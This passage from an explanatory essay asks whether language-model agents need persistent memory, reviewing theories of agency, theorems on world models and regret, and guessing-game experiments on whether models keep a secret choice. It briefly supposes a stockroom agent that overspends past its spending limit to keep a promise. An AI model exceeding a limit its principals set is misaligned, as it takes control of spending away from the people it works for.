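Barandiaran and colleagues think these definitions are too loose. Many of them take words like "goal" and "action" for granted, and they leave an observer to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. They propose three conditions instead:

- Individuality: the system sets itself apart from its surroundings through its own activity.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its actions and doesn't merely undergo what happens.
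- Normativity: it acts according to norms that arise from what it needs to keep going.

A tremor in Parkinson's disease comes from the patient's own body but serves none of the patient's norms, so it isn't an action. Kittens benefit when their mother moves them somewhere warm, but she is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemical processes produce one another and the membrane around them, each would run down without the rest, and swimming helps keep the whole network going.

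This account requires the self-sustaining organisation to last. A frozen snapshot of it, they write, is only "a picture of a dead organization". The account doesn't require an accurate picture of the world. The bacterium has no access to its own movements through space and can register only whether a concentration is rising or falling. To register a rise, it must in some way compare the present with a moment ago, but this requires very little state.

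Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that ChatGPT meets none of the three conditions. People build and maintain it, its training objective comes from outside, and it responds passively to prompts because "it has no internal state". They grant that adding memory and planning tools helps with the last problem, since the system can then write text that changes its own later input. They compare some of these tools to a person's notebook.

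The other two failures have little to do with memory. If engineers gave a model a latent state that lasted for years, nothing in that state would decay when the model worked badly, and the model would not have to do anything to stay in existence. Someone who accepts this account should therefore not expect persistent state to turn a language model into an agent.

### Being bound by plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman writes about agents that make plans, as people do. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he says that a plan settles a question about what to do, raises further questions about how to do it, and rules out options that don't fit. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he adds that planning suits creatures with limited resources, who can't think everything through again at each moment.

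Bratman gives the example of someone who decides in advance how to answer certain questions at an evening interview. The intention persists, shapes what the person thinks about in the meantime, and becomes an updated intention when the interview begins, rather than directly controlling the answers from the past. In the notation used earlier, this looks a lot like a state *z* that an update *f* carries forward.

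He also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose the young man decides to stay, then decides to fight instead, and sees neither value as outweighing the other. Each choice reflects something he cares about, so he may govern himself at each moment. But by switching, he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

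Of the four accounts, Bratman's most clearly requires a persistent state in the sense used here. That state is mainly about the agent's own choices. The agent has to know enough about the world to carry out its plans and to notice when conditions are not what it expected, but it could keep a commitment with incomplete knowledge of everything else. Bratman's account is also about planning agents in particular, so it allows for simpler agents that don't plan.

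*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) identifies the intentions of current AI agents with their structured plans and queued tool calls, and recommends explicit rules for when an agent should reconsider them. But a stored plan may not be enough for an intention. Suppose the stockroom agent's log contains its promise to order from a second supplier. If the model reads the promise and only works out how to place the order, the text functions as an intention. If it instead compares the two suppliers afresh at every step, the text is just a record of an earlier decision, even though the log is the same in both cases and the order may be too.

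| Account | Does an agent need a lasting state? | Does it need an accurate world state? |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves goals | Only if the task requires one | Only as far as the task requires |
| Predictable as rational | Its behaviour must reflect its past experience, however it stores it | Mostly, about things that matter to it |
| Maintains itself | Yes, a self-sustaining organisation | No |
| Makes and follows plans | Yes, intentions that persist and change | Enough to carry out and revise its plans |

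None of these accounts requires an agent to keep a continuously updated model of its surroundings. Dennett's comes closest, but an agent that works out the facts from a log each time satisfies it.

### The identity argument

Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett argue in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) that language-model agents fail at an earlier stage, because there is no stable thing to call an agent. They hold that any agent must meet four conditions. Observers must be able to tell it apart from its environment and from other agents (identifiability). It must remain the same agent during a run (continuity) and across separate runs (persistence). Its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another (consistency).

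They then describe four properties of language models that get in the way:

- Models are stateless, so an earlier commitment has no effect unless someone puts it back into the prompt.
- They are stochastic, so the same prompt can lead to different answers and it is hard to say which traits are stable.
- They are sensitive to wording, so a small change in a prompt can alter an agent's apparent goals.
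- They deal with the world through language, so they may lose information, and a misleading description can change what they take the situation to be.

Perrier and Bennett say that files and tools "mitigate but not cure" the problem. A memory file is more text for the model to read, and the model can still contradict it. Two agents can also share one memory store, or one agent can switch between several, which makes it harder to say how many agents there are. Perrier and Bennett suspect that making a system more stable generally makes it less versatile.

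The paper doesn't measure how unstable language model agents are, which it acknowledges is largely an empirical question. Its standard for persistence may also be unfair. Researchers can test whether an agent does the same thing when run twice from the same starting point, but they can't run this test on a person, so nobody knows whether ordinary humans would pass.

### The model or the whole system

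The model in this argument is stateless, but that doesn't show that the agent is stateless. The system that fixes a bug or books a hotel is the model together with its harness, log and files, and that system has a state that changes at every step. Similarly, a computer has memory even though the circuits that add numbers in it don't remember earlier sums.

This reply is less effective against the other three properties. If the model is erratic or easily misled, the whole system may be too, although a harness can check the model's work or restrict what it does. The reply also makes agents harder to count. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent framework that works with any language model. It keeps an agent's identity and memory in files that people can edit. If someone replaces the model and keeps the files, it is unclear whether the same agent continues. *How to Count AIs* (2026)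 proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. On that approach, an agent could survive new weights, a revised prompt and a new conversation, like the ship of Theseus as its planks are replaced one by one.

The reply also doesn't satisfy the self-maintenance account, since files and a harness don't keep themselves running. If the system is expanded to include the company that pays for the servers with revenue from customers, it does maintain itself, but then the agent is the company.

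### Having everything in view at once

In a later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (AAAI symposium series, 2026), Perrier and Bennett largely accept that the whole system is the thing to study. They define an agent's state as its current context, its memory store, a set of policy flags (on/off settings in the harness) and any retrieved documents. They then break the agent's identity into ingredients, such as a name, a role and a safety rule. An ingredient is active at a step if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next output.

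They look at short windows of consecutive steps and calculate two scores:

weak persistence = share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step

strong persistence = share of windows in which all ingredients are active at the same step

Strong persistence can never be higher than weak persistence. Suppose the stockroom agent has made a promise to a customer and has a spending limit, and its harness shows the model the promise at odd-numbered steps and the limit at even-numbered steps. Every window of two steps contains both, so weak persistence is 1. No single step contains both, so strong persistence is 0. The agent answers correctly when asked about the promise at one step and the limit at the next, but it may still overspend to keep the promise.

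Perrier and Bennett prove that adding a search tool can lower strong persistence, because long retrieved passages may push part of the agent's identity out of its context. They also prove that strong persistence is zero if the system can never hold all the ingredients at once. The second result matters less with today's long context windows, since fifty ingredients of 200 tokens each take up only 10,000 tokens. The more likely problem is that the harness leaves an ingredient out.

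These conditions don't favour one kind of memory. An agent whose full log fits in its context can access every ingredient once it has entered the log, so it can score perfectly without any other persistent state. Perrier and Bennett expect agents with an explicit, stateful controller to do best overall, but they had not yet tested this.

Strong persistence requires all the ingredients to be present together at only one step in the window, so the agent might make its payment at another step, when some are missing. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only the step where the agent decides, in which case the two scores are the same. The result also depends on whether researchers count an ingredient such as a spending limit as active whenever it is in the memory store, or only when it is in the prompt.

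Text in the prompt can also fail to have its intended effect. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers repeatedly induced a state resembling dissociation in a model that had been assigned a persona. They concluded that keeping the persona's description in context was not enough to preserve the persona. A conversation could seem to recover while the model still spoke as someone else.

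### Acting without new memories

People with severe anterograde amnesia can't form lasting memories of new events. They can still follow a conversation, give reasons for an opinion and make a cup of tea, though a few minutes later they may remember none of it. They are plainly agents while they do these things, so an inability to remember new events can't by itself rule out agency.

People with episodic amnesia, who cannot recall events from their own lives, can still understand time and consider the future consequences of their choices. WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'* (2014) attributes this finding to the philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues, who studied K.C., a man with this kind of amnesia. Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022) note that people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area needed for forming such memories, imagine future events in less detail but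 can still turn down a small immediate reward for a larger one later.

But that choice takes only a moment. Collecting the reward next month requires a memory or a reminder, and a project such as renovating a kitchen requires hundreds of them. People with severe amnesia can keep the values and long-term policies they had before, but they can't carry a new plan forward unaided. In Bratman's terms, they can govern themselves at a time but are much less able to do so over time. This suggests that agency comes in degrees, and that a person or a system can have a lot of one kind and little of another. It also makes Demski's doubt about systems without memory more specific, since they would first lack the ability to pursue new long-term projects.

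A notebook can restore some of that ability. The person has to remember to open it, understand the notes and trust them enough to act without reopening every decision. A harness can put the notes in front of the model each time, but the model still has to understand and trust them. Whoever writes the notes also has a good deal of control over the resulting plans. If a carer decides what goes in the notebook, the plans are partly the carer's, and the same is true when a harness determines what an agent keeps.

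Amnesia is only a partial analogy for a language model. People with amnesia still have bodies that keep themselves alive, moods that outlast the events that caused them, and often the ability to learn new skills through practice. A model with fixed weights has none of these between calls. It can, however, read an exact record of thousands of earlier steps, which no person with amnesia can hold in mind. Amnesia shows that someone can act for reasons without forming new memories of events, but not that a system could do so with no lasting state of any kind.

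## What the theorems show about models and memory

Several theorems show that any agent that does well at some set of tasks must have a certain internal structure, whichever definition of agency we use. People cite these theorems to argue that capable agents need a world model or a persistent state. Most of them concern world models. The ones about memory show that an agent must tell certain histories apart, which it can do with or without a state that it carries forward.

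### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which hold some outcome steady against disturbances. One of their examples is a cow's brain, which keeps the blood at the right temperature when a cold wind blows. The rest of the system is in some state *s*, the regulator responds with *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The best regulator is the one that makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

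H = −Σ P(*z*) log P(*z*)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

The proof is short. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. It may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator has one response for each state:

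*r* = *h*(*s*)

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" is much weaker than the title suggests. They call a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping *h*". But *h* can be constant, in which case the regulator does the same thing whatever happens. The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others can do just as well without being models, and call them unnecessarily complex.

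Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the regulator in the proof sees *s* directly, so it has nothing to work out, and a device that merely copied its input would count as a model. A commenter on the post also objected to the use of entropy, because a regulator that does nothing, and so leaves the streets full of garbage every day, has perfectly regular outcomes. Wentworth replied that one can usually define the outcome so that low entropy means getting what one wants. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

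In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. Their agent has an internal state *x*, a rule for choosing an action from *x*, and a rule for updating *x* after each observation. The agent is a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, things always stay within the range that counts as good. An observer can then interpret each internal state *x* as a belief that the environment is in one of the situations that can occur together with *x*. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the evidence, although the agent may forget some of it.

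This version applies to everything because the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can credit it with only one, unchanging belief, roughly that the door is where it should be. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem can't establish how much an agent has to know. It also can't show that an agent needs a state, because it assumes that the agent has one and updates it.

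### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more substantial result for an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probabilities P.

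The simplest goals are to reach certain states, either at once, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained, so that the agent has to achieve them in order, and the number of links is the goal's depth *n*. They can also be joined with "or". The agent is a fixed rule that chooses an action given the history so far and the goal. It has failure rate *d* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least (1 − *d*) times the highest that any agent could achieve.

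Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of each P from the agent's choices alone, without looking inside it. For any depth above 1, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

With a failure rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Goal depth *n* | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.024 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

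An agent that can pursue long chains of goals must therefore have accurate knowledge of how its environment behaves. This holds even for an agent that often fails. With a failure rate of 0.9 and goals of depth 501, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most 0.1. Rare events are an exception, because at depth 501 the error bound for an event with probability 0.001 is twice that probability, so the theorem allows the agent to act as if the event never happens.

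The method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.7, and the agent has to place ten orders. It can aim for "at most *r* arrive on time" or "more than *r* arrive on time", and has to show its choice by its first action.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Chance of more than *r* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
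| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A perfect agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at *r* = 7. Anyone who asks it the question for each value of *r* can find the switch and conclude that the supplier's probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More orders would narrow the range. An agent with a positive failure rate may switch a little early or late, making the estimate less exact.

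Each trial takes two links of the chain, one for the action and one for its result, and the first action takes one more, so a goal of depth *n* contains N = (*n* − 1)/2 trials. The bound is then √(P(1 − P)/N) divided by √(1 − *d*). The numerator is the standard error of a probability estimated from N trials, so about as much can be learned from the agent's choices as from observing the environment N times.

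The theorem assumes a limit on how badly an agent fails at any goal, a condition real agents rarely meet. Richens and colleagues therefore tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth *n*.

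A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must achieve with their first action. Such an agent can act perfectly without revealing anything about the size of any transition probability. For example, to choose whichever of two suppliers is more likely to deliver tomorrow, it only has to know which is more reliable. Its choice doesn't show whether that supplier delivers 90 percent of the time or 20 percent. Exact probabilities start to matter when an agent has to weigh one sequence of events against another.

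### A model of change without an estimate of the present

These theorems assume a fully observed environment. In the stockroom, a screen would always show where every parcel is, including those still on the road. The agent would have to know that a shipped parcel has an even chance of arriving by the next day, but would never have to estimate where a parcel is now. The theorems therefore cover knowledge of how the world changes, but not whether an agent must keep a running estimate of its current state.

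Richens and colleagues define a world model as something that predicts transitions between states, as distinct from a representation of the current state. They write that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn if it could not see its whole environment. They claim only that the agent's choices contain the information in its world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

The paper says the result favours designs with an explicit world model, and cites LeCun's as an example. But the result supports only the world model in his design, not the writable memory, which an agent in a fully observed environment could do without. It also counts against Brooks's idea that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, but not against his advice to look at the world instead of remembering it.

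The theorem is also compatible with how language-model agents work today. A world model can be in the fixed weights, and the proof doesn't require it to change during use. The agent's rule can depend on the whole history, so the agent can also use a log.

Researchers can learn about an agent's memory only by hiding part of the environment from it. If the agent sees only its own history, whatever it knows about its situation has to be in its memory, so a theorem has to be about how the agent turns a history into a memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems are also limited because they assume the agent is always told its task, and the world model comes from comparing what it does under different tasks.

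### Agents that act at random or cannot see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result in two directions. The first is to agents that choose partly at random. These must have a failure rate below one half, because an agent that answered every either-or goal by flipping a coin would succeed half the time, and nobody could learn anything from its choices. With N trials, the error is at most

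√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − *d*)/(1 − 2*d*))

For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 501, this comes to about 0.046, compared with 0.033 for an agent that doesn't randomise. So an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random, although it can hide some of what it knows.

In the other extension, to partial observability, Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent sees only partial or unreliable signs of the true state. It holds even if every state looks the same, which is surprising because it means that an agent that can't see anything must still know how the world works.

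The goals are still about the true states, so whoever judges success must be able to observe them, even though the agent can't. The goals also have no time limit. For example, a blind stockroom agent might bet that more than six of its next ten orders will arrive on time. It can press buttons at random until it has placed ten orders. Someone who can see the deliveries then counts how many were on time, and the agent may never find out whether it won. Pressing buttons at random works as well as any other strategy, because the agent will eventually place all ten orders. Its only informed decision was the bet, which required knowing the supplier's probability of delivering on time.

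The blind agent therefore needs a world model but almost no memory, since it only has to remember whether it has made its first move. Cifuentes gives another example in which randomness takes the place of memory. An agent has to take one action in a first state and a different action in a second, but the two states look identical. It gets stuck forever if it always responds to the same sight in the same way, but eventually gets through if it chooses at random each time.

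Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, and that it does fail in some environments if the goals are about what the agent observes. For example, where everything looks the same to the agent, it can meet such goals without knowing any of the true probabilities. Both conditions apply to some degree to an agent that works for people, since tasks have deadlines and users often judge the result by what they and the agent can both see, so the theorem doesn't settle what such an agent must remember.

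### Bets that depend on the past

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses memory directly. The agent sees only observations, and each task is a bet about future ones. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, such as "phone the supplier" and "the supplier says that the parcel has shipped". The agent bets on whether the result will be in that set, the actions then take place, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. The agent doesn't choose the actions, so the task measures only how well it predicts their results.

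Let *p* be the probability of the result given everything the agent has observed. The best possible agent bets on the likelier side and wins with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. Regret measures the shortfall from this, in the same way as the failure rate above:

regret = 1 − (agent's chance of winning) / (best possible chance of winning)

If *m* is the distance between *p* and one half, and *w* is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, a little algebra gives

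regret = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

If *p* = 0.8, then *m* is 0.3 and the fraction is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An agent that always makes the worse bet wins 20 percent of the time instead of 80, so its regret is 0.75. Mistakes add almost no regret when a bet is close to a coin flip but a lot when one side is clearly better, so an agent with low average regret must bet correctly on most of the clear cases. Suppose the average regret is 0.03 and half the bets have *m* of at least 0.3. On those bets, the agent chooses the worse side at most 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75), or 8 percent, of the time.

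Nayebi needs only a guarantee of average performance, whereas Richens and colleagues needed a guarantee for every goal. His result is therefore more relevant to real agents, which do well overall but fail at some things.

The theorem about memory compares pairs of histories that end with the same observation. For example, in two versions of the stockroom, the agent has just found the shelf empty. In one, a "shipped" message arrived the day before, and the probability that the parcel has shipped is 0.80. In the other, no message came, and the same calculation with the earlier figures gives 0.10. The agent now has to bet on whether the supplier, who always tells the truth, will say on the phone that the parcel has shipped.

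| How the agent bets | Chance of winning after a message | Chance of winning without one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "shipped" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Always "not shipped" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| "Shipped" only if a message came | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |

An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, or flip the same coin. It can't get its average regret below 0.375. The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the agent bets "shipped" with probability *q* in both cases, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q* in one and *q* in the other, and these always add up to 1. If both cases are at least γ away from a coin flip, its average regret over the pair is at least half of 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Averaged over all pairs and tests, this becomes

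average regret ≥ (share of cases in which memory merges such a pair) × 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

To achieve low regret, an agent must therefore keep histories separate in memory when they call for confident but opposite predictions. Standard theory had already shown that keeping a belief state is enough for an agent to act optimally. Nayebi shows that some of the same distinctions are also necessary to do well on these tasks.

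### Only distinctions that matter

The theorem requires an agent to remember only the distinctions that its tasks test. Suppose the question is instead whether the parcel will be on the shelf tomorrow. A parcel on its way arrives by the next day with probability 0.5, so if the supplier ships nothing overnight, the probability that it will be there is 0.40 after a message and 0.05 without one. "No" is the more likely answer in both cases, so an agent that faces only this question can forget the message without becoming less accurate.

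More demanding bets require finer distinctions. Nayebi also lets the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If that chance is 0.2, the agent should bet on the parcel after a message and take the lottery otherwise, so it now has to remember the message. Varying the lottery's chance of winning makes it possible to recover the probabilities themselves. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an ideal agent prefers betting on a result with probability 0.8 to exactly eight of them. Simple bets can't reveal this because an agent bets the same way whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.9. Many practical decisions resemble the choice between the bet and the lottery, such as whether waiting for the parcel is worth the risk of running out of stock.

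The theorem's guarantee is also weak for distinctions that rarely matter. If confusing a particular pair of histories affects one test in a hundred, and γ is 0.3, the theorem guarantees an average regret of only 0.00375, so an agent can score well on its evaluation even if it has forgotten that the goods were fragile.

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, show more exactly when ignorance of the true state is costly. For a choice between two actions, let δ be the difference in their costs, which depends on the true state. Compared with an agent that can see everything, even the best agent that can't loses on average

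½ ( E|δ| − |E δ| )

where E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs. Suppose that ordering from a second supplier wastes $50 if the parcel has shipped, and that waiting loses $30 in sales if it hasn't. With a probability of 0.80 that it has shipped, E|δ| is 46 and |E δ| is 34, so the loss is $6. This is the cost of waiting and being wrong one time in five. If the stockroom has enough goods for a month, waiting is best whether or not the parcel has shipped, and the loss is zero however uncertain the agent is.

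The information an agent needs to choose an action can also be very compact. Meng and colleagues consider two actions that each move an object to an uncertain place on a flat surface, where the loss is the object's squared distance from a target. Three numbers computed from the history are enough to choose the better action for every possible target, even if the object's true state is very complicated. Two give the difference between the average landing places, and the third reflects how spread out the landings are. So a theorem that requires "belief-like" memory does not necessarily require a full probability distribution over situations.

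### What counts as memory

Nayebi defines memory as any function of the history:

*M* = *f*(*h*)

The agent's bets may depend on the history only through *M*, but the function *f* that computes *M* from the history is otherwise unrestricted. If *f* returns the history unchanged, *M* is the complete log, which can't violate the theorem because it never merges two different histories. Notes on the present situation also count as memory, as do the numbers a transformer computes internally while reading a log. The transformers that learned the fractal of beliefs had made the kind of distinctions Nayebi's theorem requires, and they computed them from their input text.

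The definition contains no update rule either. It relates the memory at one moment to the history at that moment, not to the memory a step earlier. An agent that keeps only the log after each action and works out the situation again from it still has a valid *M*. In the notation used earlier, the theorem doesn't require *z*(*t*+1) to come from *z*(*t*). It requires the agent to make certain distinctions, but in any format and by any method.

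Nayebi sometimes describes the results as stronger than they are. One corollary is about regimes, which are lasting conditions that change the right answer to the same question, such as a strike at the supplier. Nayebi says it shows that agents need persistent variables that track the regime, and compares these variables to emotions. But the corollary requires only that *M* differ between two histories when a difference in regime reverses the best bet. An agent can meet that condition without keeping a persistent variable if it reads about the strike in its log each time.

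Another corollary is that the memories of any two agents with vanishing regret will match, up to a relabelling, if the agents were tested on the same tasks and each memory contains only the distinctions those tests require. This would suggest that capable agents whose memories meet that condition converge on something like a shared world state. A log does not meet it, because it contains many other distinctions. Even matching memories could take different forms, such as a paragraph of text in one agent and a vector in the other.

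Other work uses "memory" just as broadly. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) calls memory "a theoretical necessity" under partial observability, but lists recurrent states, token histories and external stores as different ways to provide it. Quoting the first statement in favour of latent state without the list omits what matters for this dispute, which is that token histories and external stores can also provide the memory.

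### What would force an agent to store and update a state

A theorem could require a stored state if it limited what the agent can look back at, as Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem does. The regulator receives information, has to reduce it to a memory *M*, and only then learns which task it will face. It can't return to the original information. Wentworth assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different behaviour in at least one task. He also assumes that the regulator plays optimally and that *M* contains as little information as possible. Under these conditions, *M* contains exactly the belief state, in some encoding.

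Compaction puts an agent in much the same position, because the summary replaces the log before anyone knows what the user will ask next. An agent with its full log, or with a searchable archive, doesn't face this bottleneck, so Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to it. The argument also shows only that an agent needs a good memory when the information disappears, not that it must revise that memory at every step.

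A limited context window has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can see only its last thousand steps, and the "shipped" message arrived two thousand steps ago. No function of the visible steps can distinguish the two versions of the stockroom, so Nayebi's theorem guarantees regret if the tasks test the difference. A single stored bit would solve the problem. This is the clearest theoretical advantage of a persistent state over a log, but it depends on the log having lost its early entries.

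A theorem would also have to limit computation to prove that an agent must update its state. Nayebi's theorem sets no limit on how hard *f* is to compute, so it applies equally to an agent that needs an hour to reread its log and one that answers at once. It shows that a model with low regret must have found the right distinctions, but not that a model with a complete log will find them. The results on swapping balls show how hard finding them can be in a single pass.

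A memory can also be good enough for today's bets without being good enough to update. Suppose an agent only ever has to say whether the parcel has more likely shipped than not, so one bit of memory is enough. The bit is "yes" whether the probability is 0.80 or 0.95. The shelf then stays empty for three more days, with nothing new from the supplier, and each day halves the odds that the parcel has shipped. Starting from 0.80, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:2, so the right answer is now "no". Starting from 0.95, they fall from 19:1 to about 2.4:1, so it is still "yes". An agent with a log can work out the new bit from the whole history, but an agent that kept only the old bit can't tell which case it is in.

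An agent that relies on a persistent state therefore has to keep more than Nayebi's theorem requires for the current bet. It also needs whatever will affect its later updates, including facts that don't affect its current decisions.

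## Whether a language model can hold an unspoken commitment

A complete log lets an agent recompute anything that follows from it, but it doesn't contain a choice the agent made and never wrote down. Suppose a manager asks the stockroom agent to privately choose the highest price it will pay and then negotiate with a supplier. If the figure isn't in the log, the agent can't look it up at the next step, so either it kept the figure somewhere else or it no longer has one. Researchers mostly study such commitments through guessing games, because the answers are easy to check.

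### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a language model answering the questions doesn't pick an object and stick to it. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and every object that still fits remains possible until the model names one. Users can check this by giving up, asking for the object, and then regenerating the reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers, which wouldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

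Consistent answers are weak evidence that a model has chosen anything. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) asked models to pick a secret word from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradicting itself in 95.5 percent of games, and the cheapest model in the same family did so in 82.5 percent. The models could have done this by remembering a word or by improvising answers that fit their earlier ones.

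In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to observe the choice directly. After each turn of a guessing game, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which of ten options it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns when the options were numbers, and on 23 percent when they were things. They conclude that the model's internal belief about its target drifts.

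When a model's belief seems to drift, the model may never have held one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run of a given model then had the same text and weights, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten.

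The models kept a choice consistently once it was in the text. When the instructions named a secret option, the models put about 99.9 percent of their probability on it, and the drift nearly disappeared. The same happened when a model picked an option at random and Shkolnikov added that pick to the text.

Luo and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to keep its reported choice close to the one it first reported. After training, the report changed on 14 percent of turns instead of 37, but the model still contradicted itself in every game and had not learned to answer questions in line with its report.

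### Probabilities that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that doesn't ask the model to reveal anything. They told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and then asked whether it was one particular number. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model always chooses a number and answers honestly, then

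P("yes" to 1) + P("yes" to 2) + … + P("yes" to 10) = 1

For example, a model that thinks of 7 in 60 percent of trials and 3 in the rest will say "yes" to 7 with probability 0.6 and to 3 with probability 0.4, which add up to one. If the total is far from one, the model had no number in mind or didn't answer truthfully.

Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05 because they answered "no" to almost every guess. Any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is a plausible reply for a model with no number to check against. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, reached 0.64. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, at 0.98, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 1.085, came closest to one.

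A model can pass this test without choosing a number. If it always answers "yes" to seven and "no" to everything else, its total is exactly one, even if it chooses nothing in any particular game. GPT-4o came close to this pattern, answering "yes" to seven in 60.5 percent of trials, to six in 20 percent and to eight in 12.5 percent. When the researchers made its output less random, "yes" to seven rose to 89.5 percent and the total was 0.985.

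The total near one seems to have been a coincidence, because it changed with the range of numbers. With numbers from 1 to 3, the same model's total was 2.18, so on average it said "yes" to each number about 73 percent of the time. With numbers from 1 to 20, the total was 0.08.

### Contradictions in a long game

Huang and colleagues then had models choose an object and compare it with others in size, length, weight, density or hardness. A typical question was whether the object was heavier than an elephant. A game ended when no object on a list of 60 could fit all the answers, or after 250 questions. GPT-4o mini never reached the end in 200 games. The researchers ran GPT-4o with and without help:

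| What GPT-4o received | Average questions before a contradiction | Games finished |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| The correct rankings of the objects | 55.3 | 3.0% |
| Its object, repeated at every step | 68.3 | 21.0% |
| Both | 87.8 | 27.5% |

The lack of a stable internal choice, which Huang and colleagues conclude is the main problem, can't be the whole cause of GPT-4o's contradictions. GPT-4o still failed 79 percent of games when it could see the object at every step, and nearly three-quarters when it also had the rankings. If contradictions arise at a constant rate, finishing 13.5 percent of games without help means about one contradiction per 125 questions, compared with about one per 194 with both kinds of help. The help therefore removed only about a third of the contradictions, so GPT-4o must also have made mistakes in comparisons for which it had all the information.

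A third experiment used a number trick in which the model is asked to think of four numbers, duplicate them, move them around, set one aside and discard others. If it follows the steps correctly, the last number left matches the one it set aside. Models that answered directly produced a match in at most 26 percent of trials, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150.

But DeepSeek-R1 could choose four numbers when the final question arrived and work through all the steps in its reasoning, so it didn't need to remember anything from the start of the trick. The score also depends only on whether the two numbers match, so a model that answered "seven" both times would pass.

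### An impossibility theorem

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that the problem is structural. In Hangman, the host picks a word, the other player guesses letters, and the host shows where each letter occurs. Baldelli and colleagues consider a public-only agent, whose reply depends only on the visible conversation *h*, the new message and fresh randomness:

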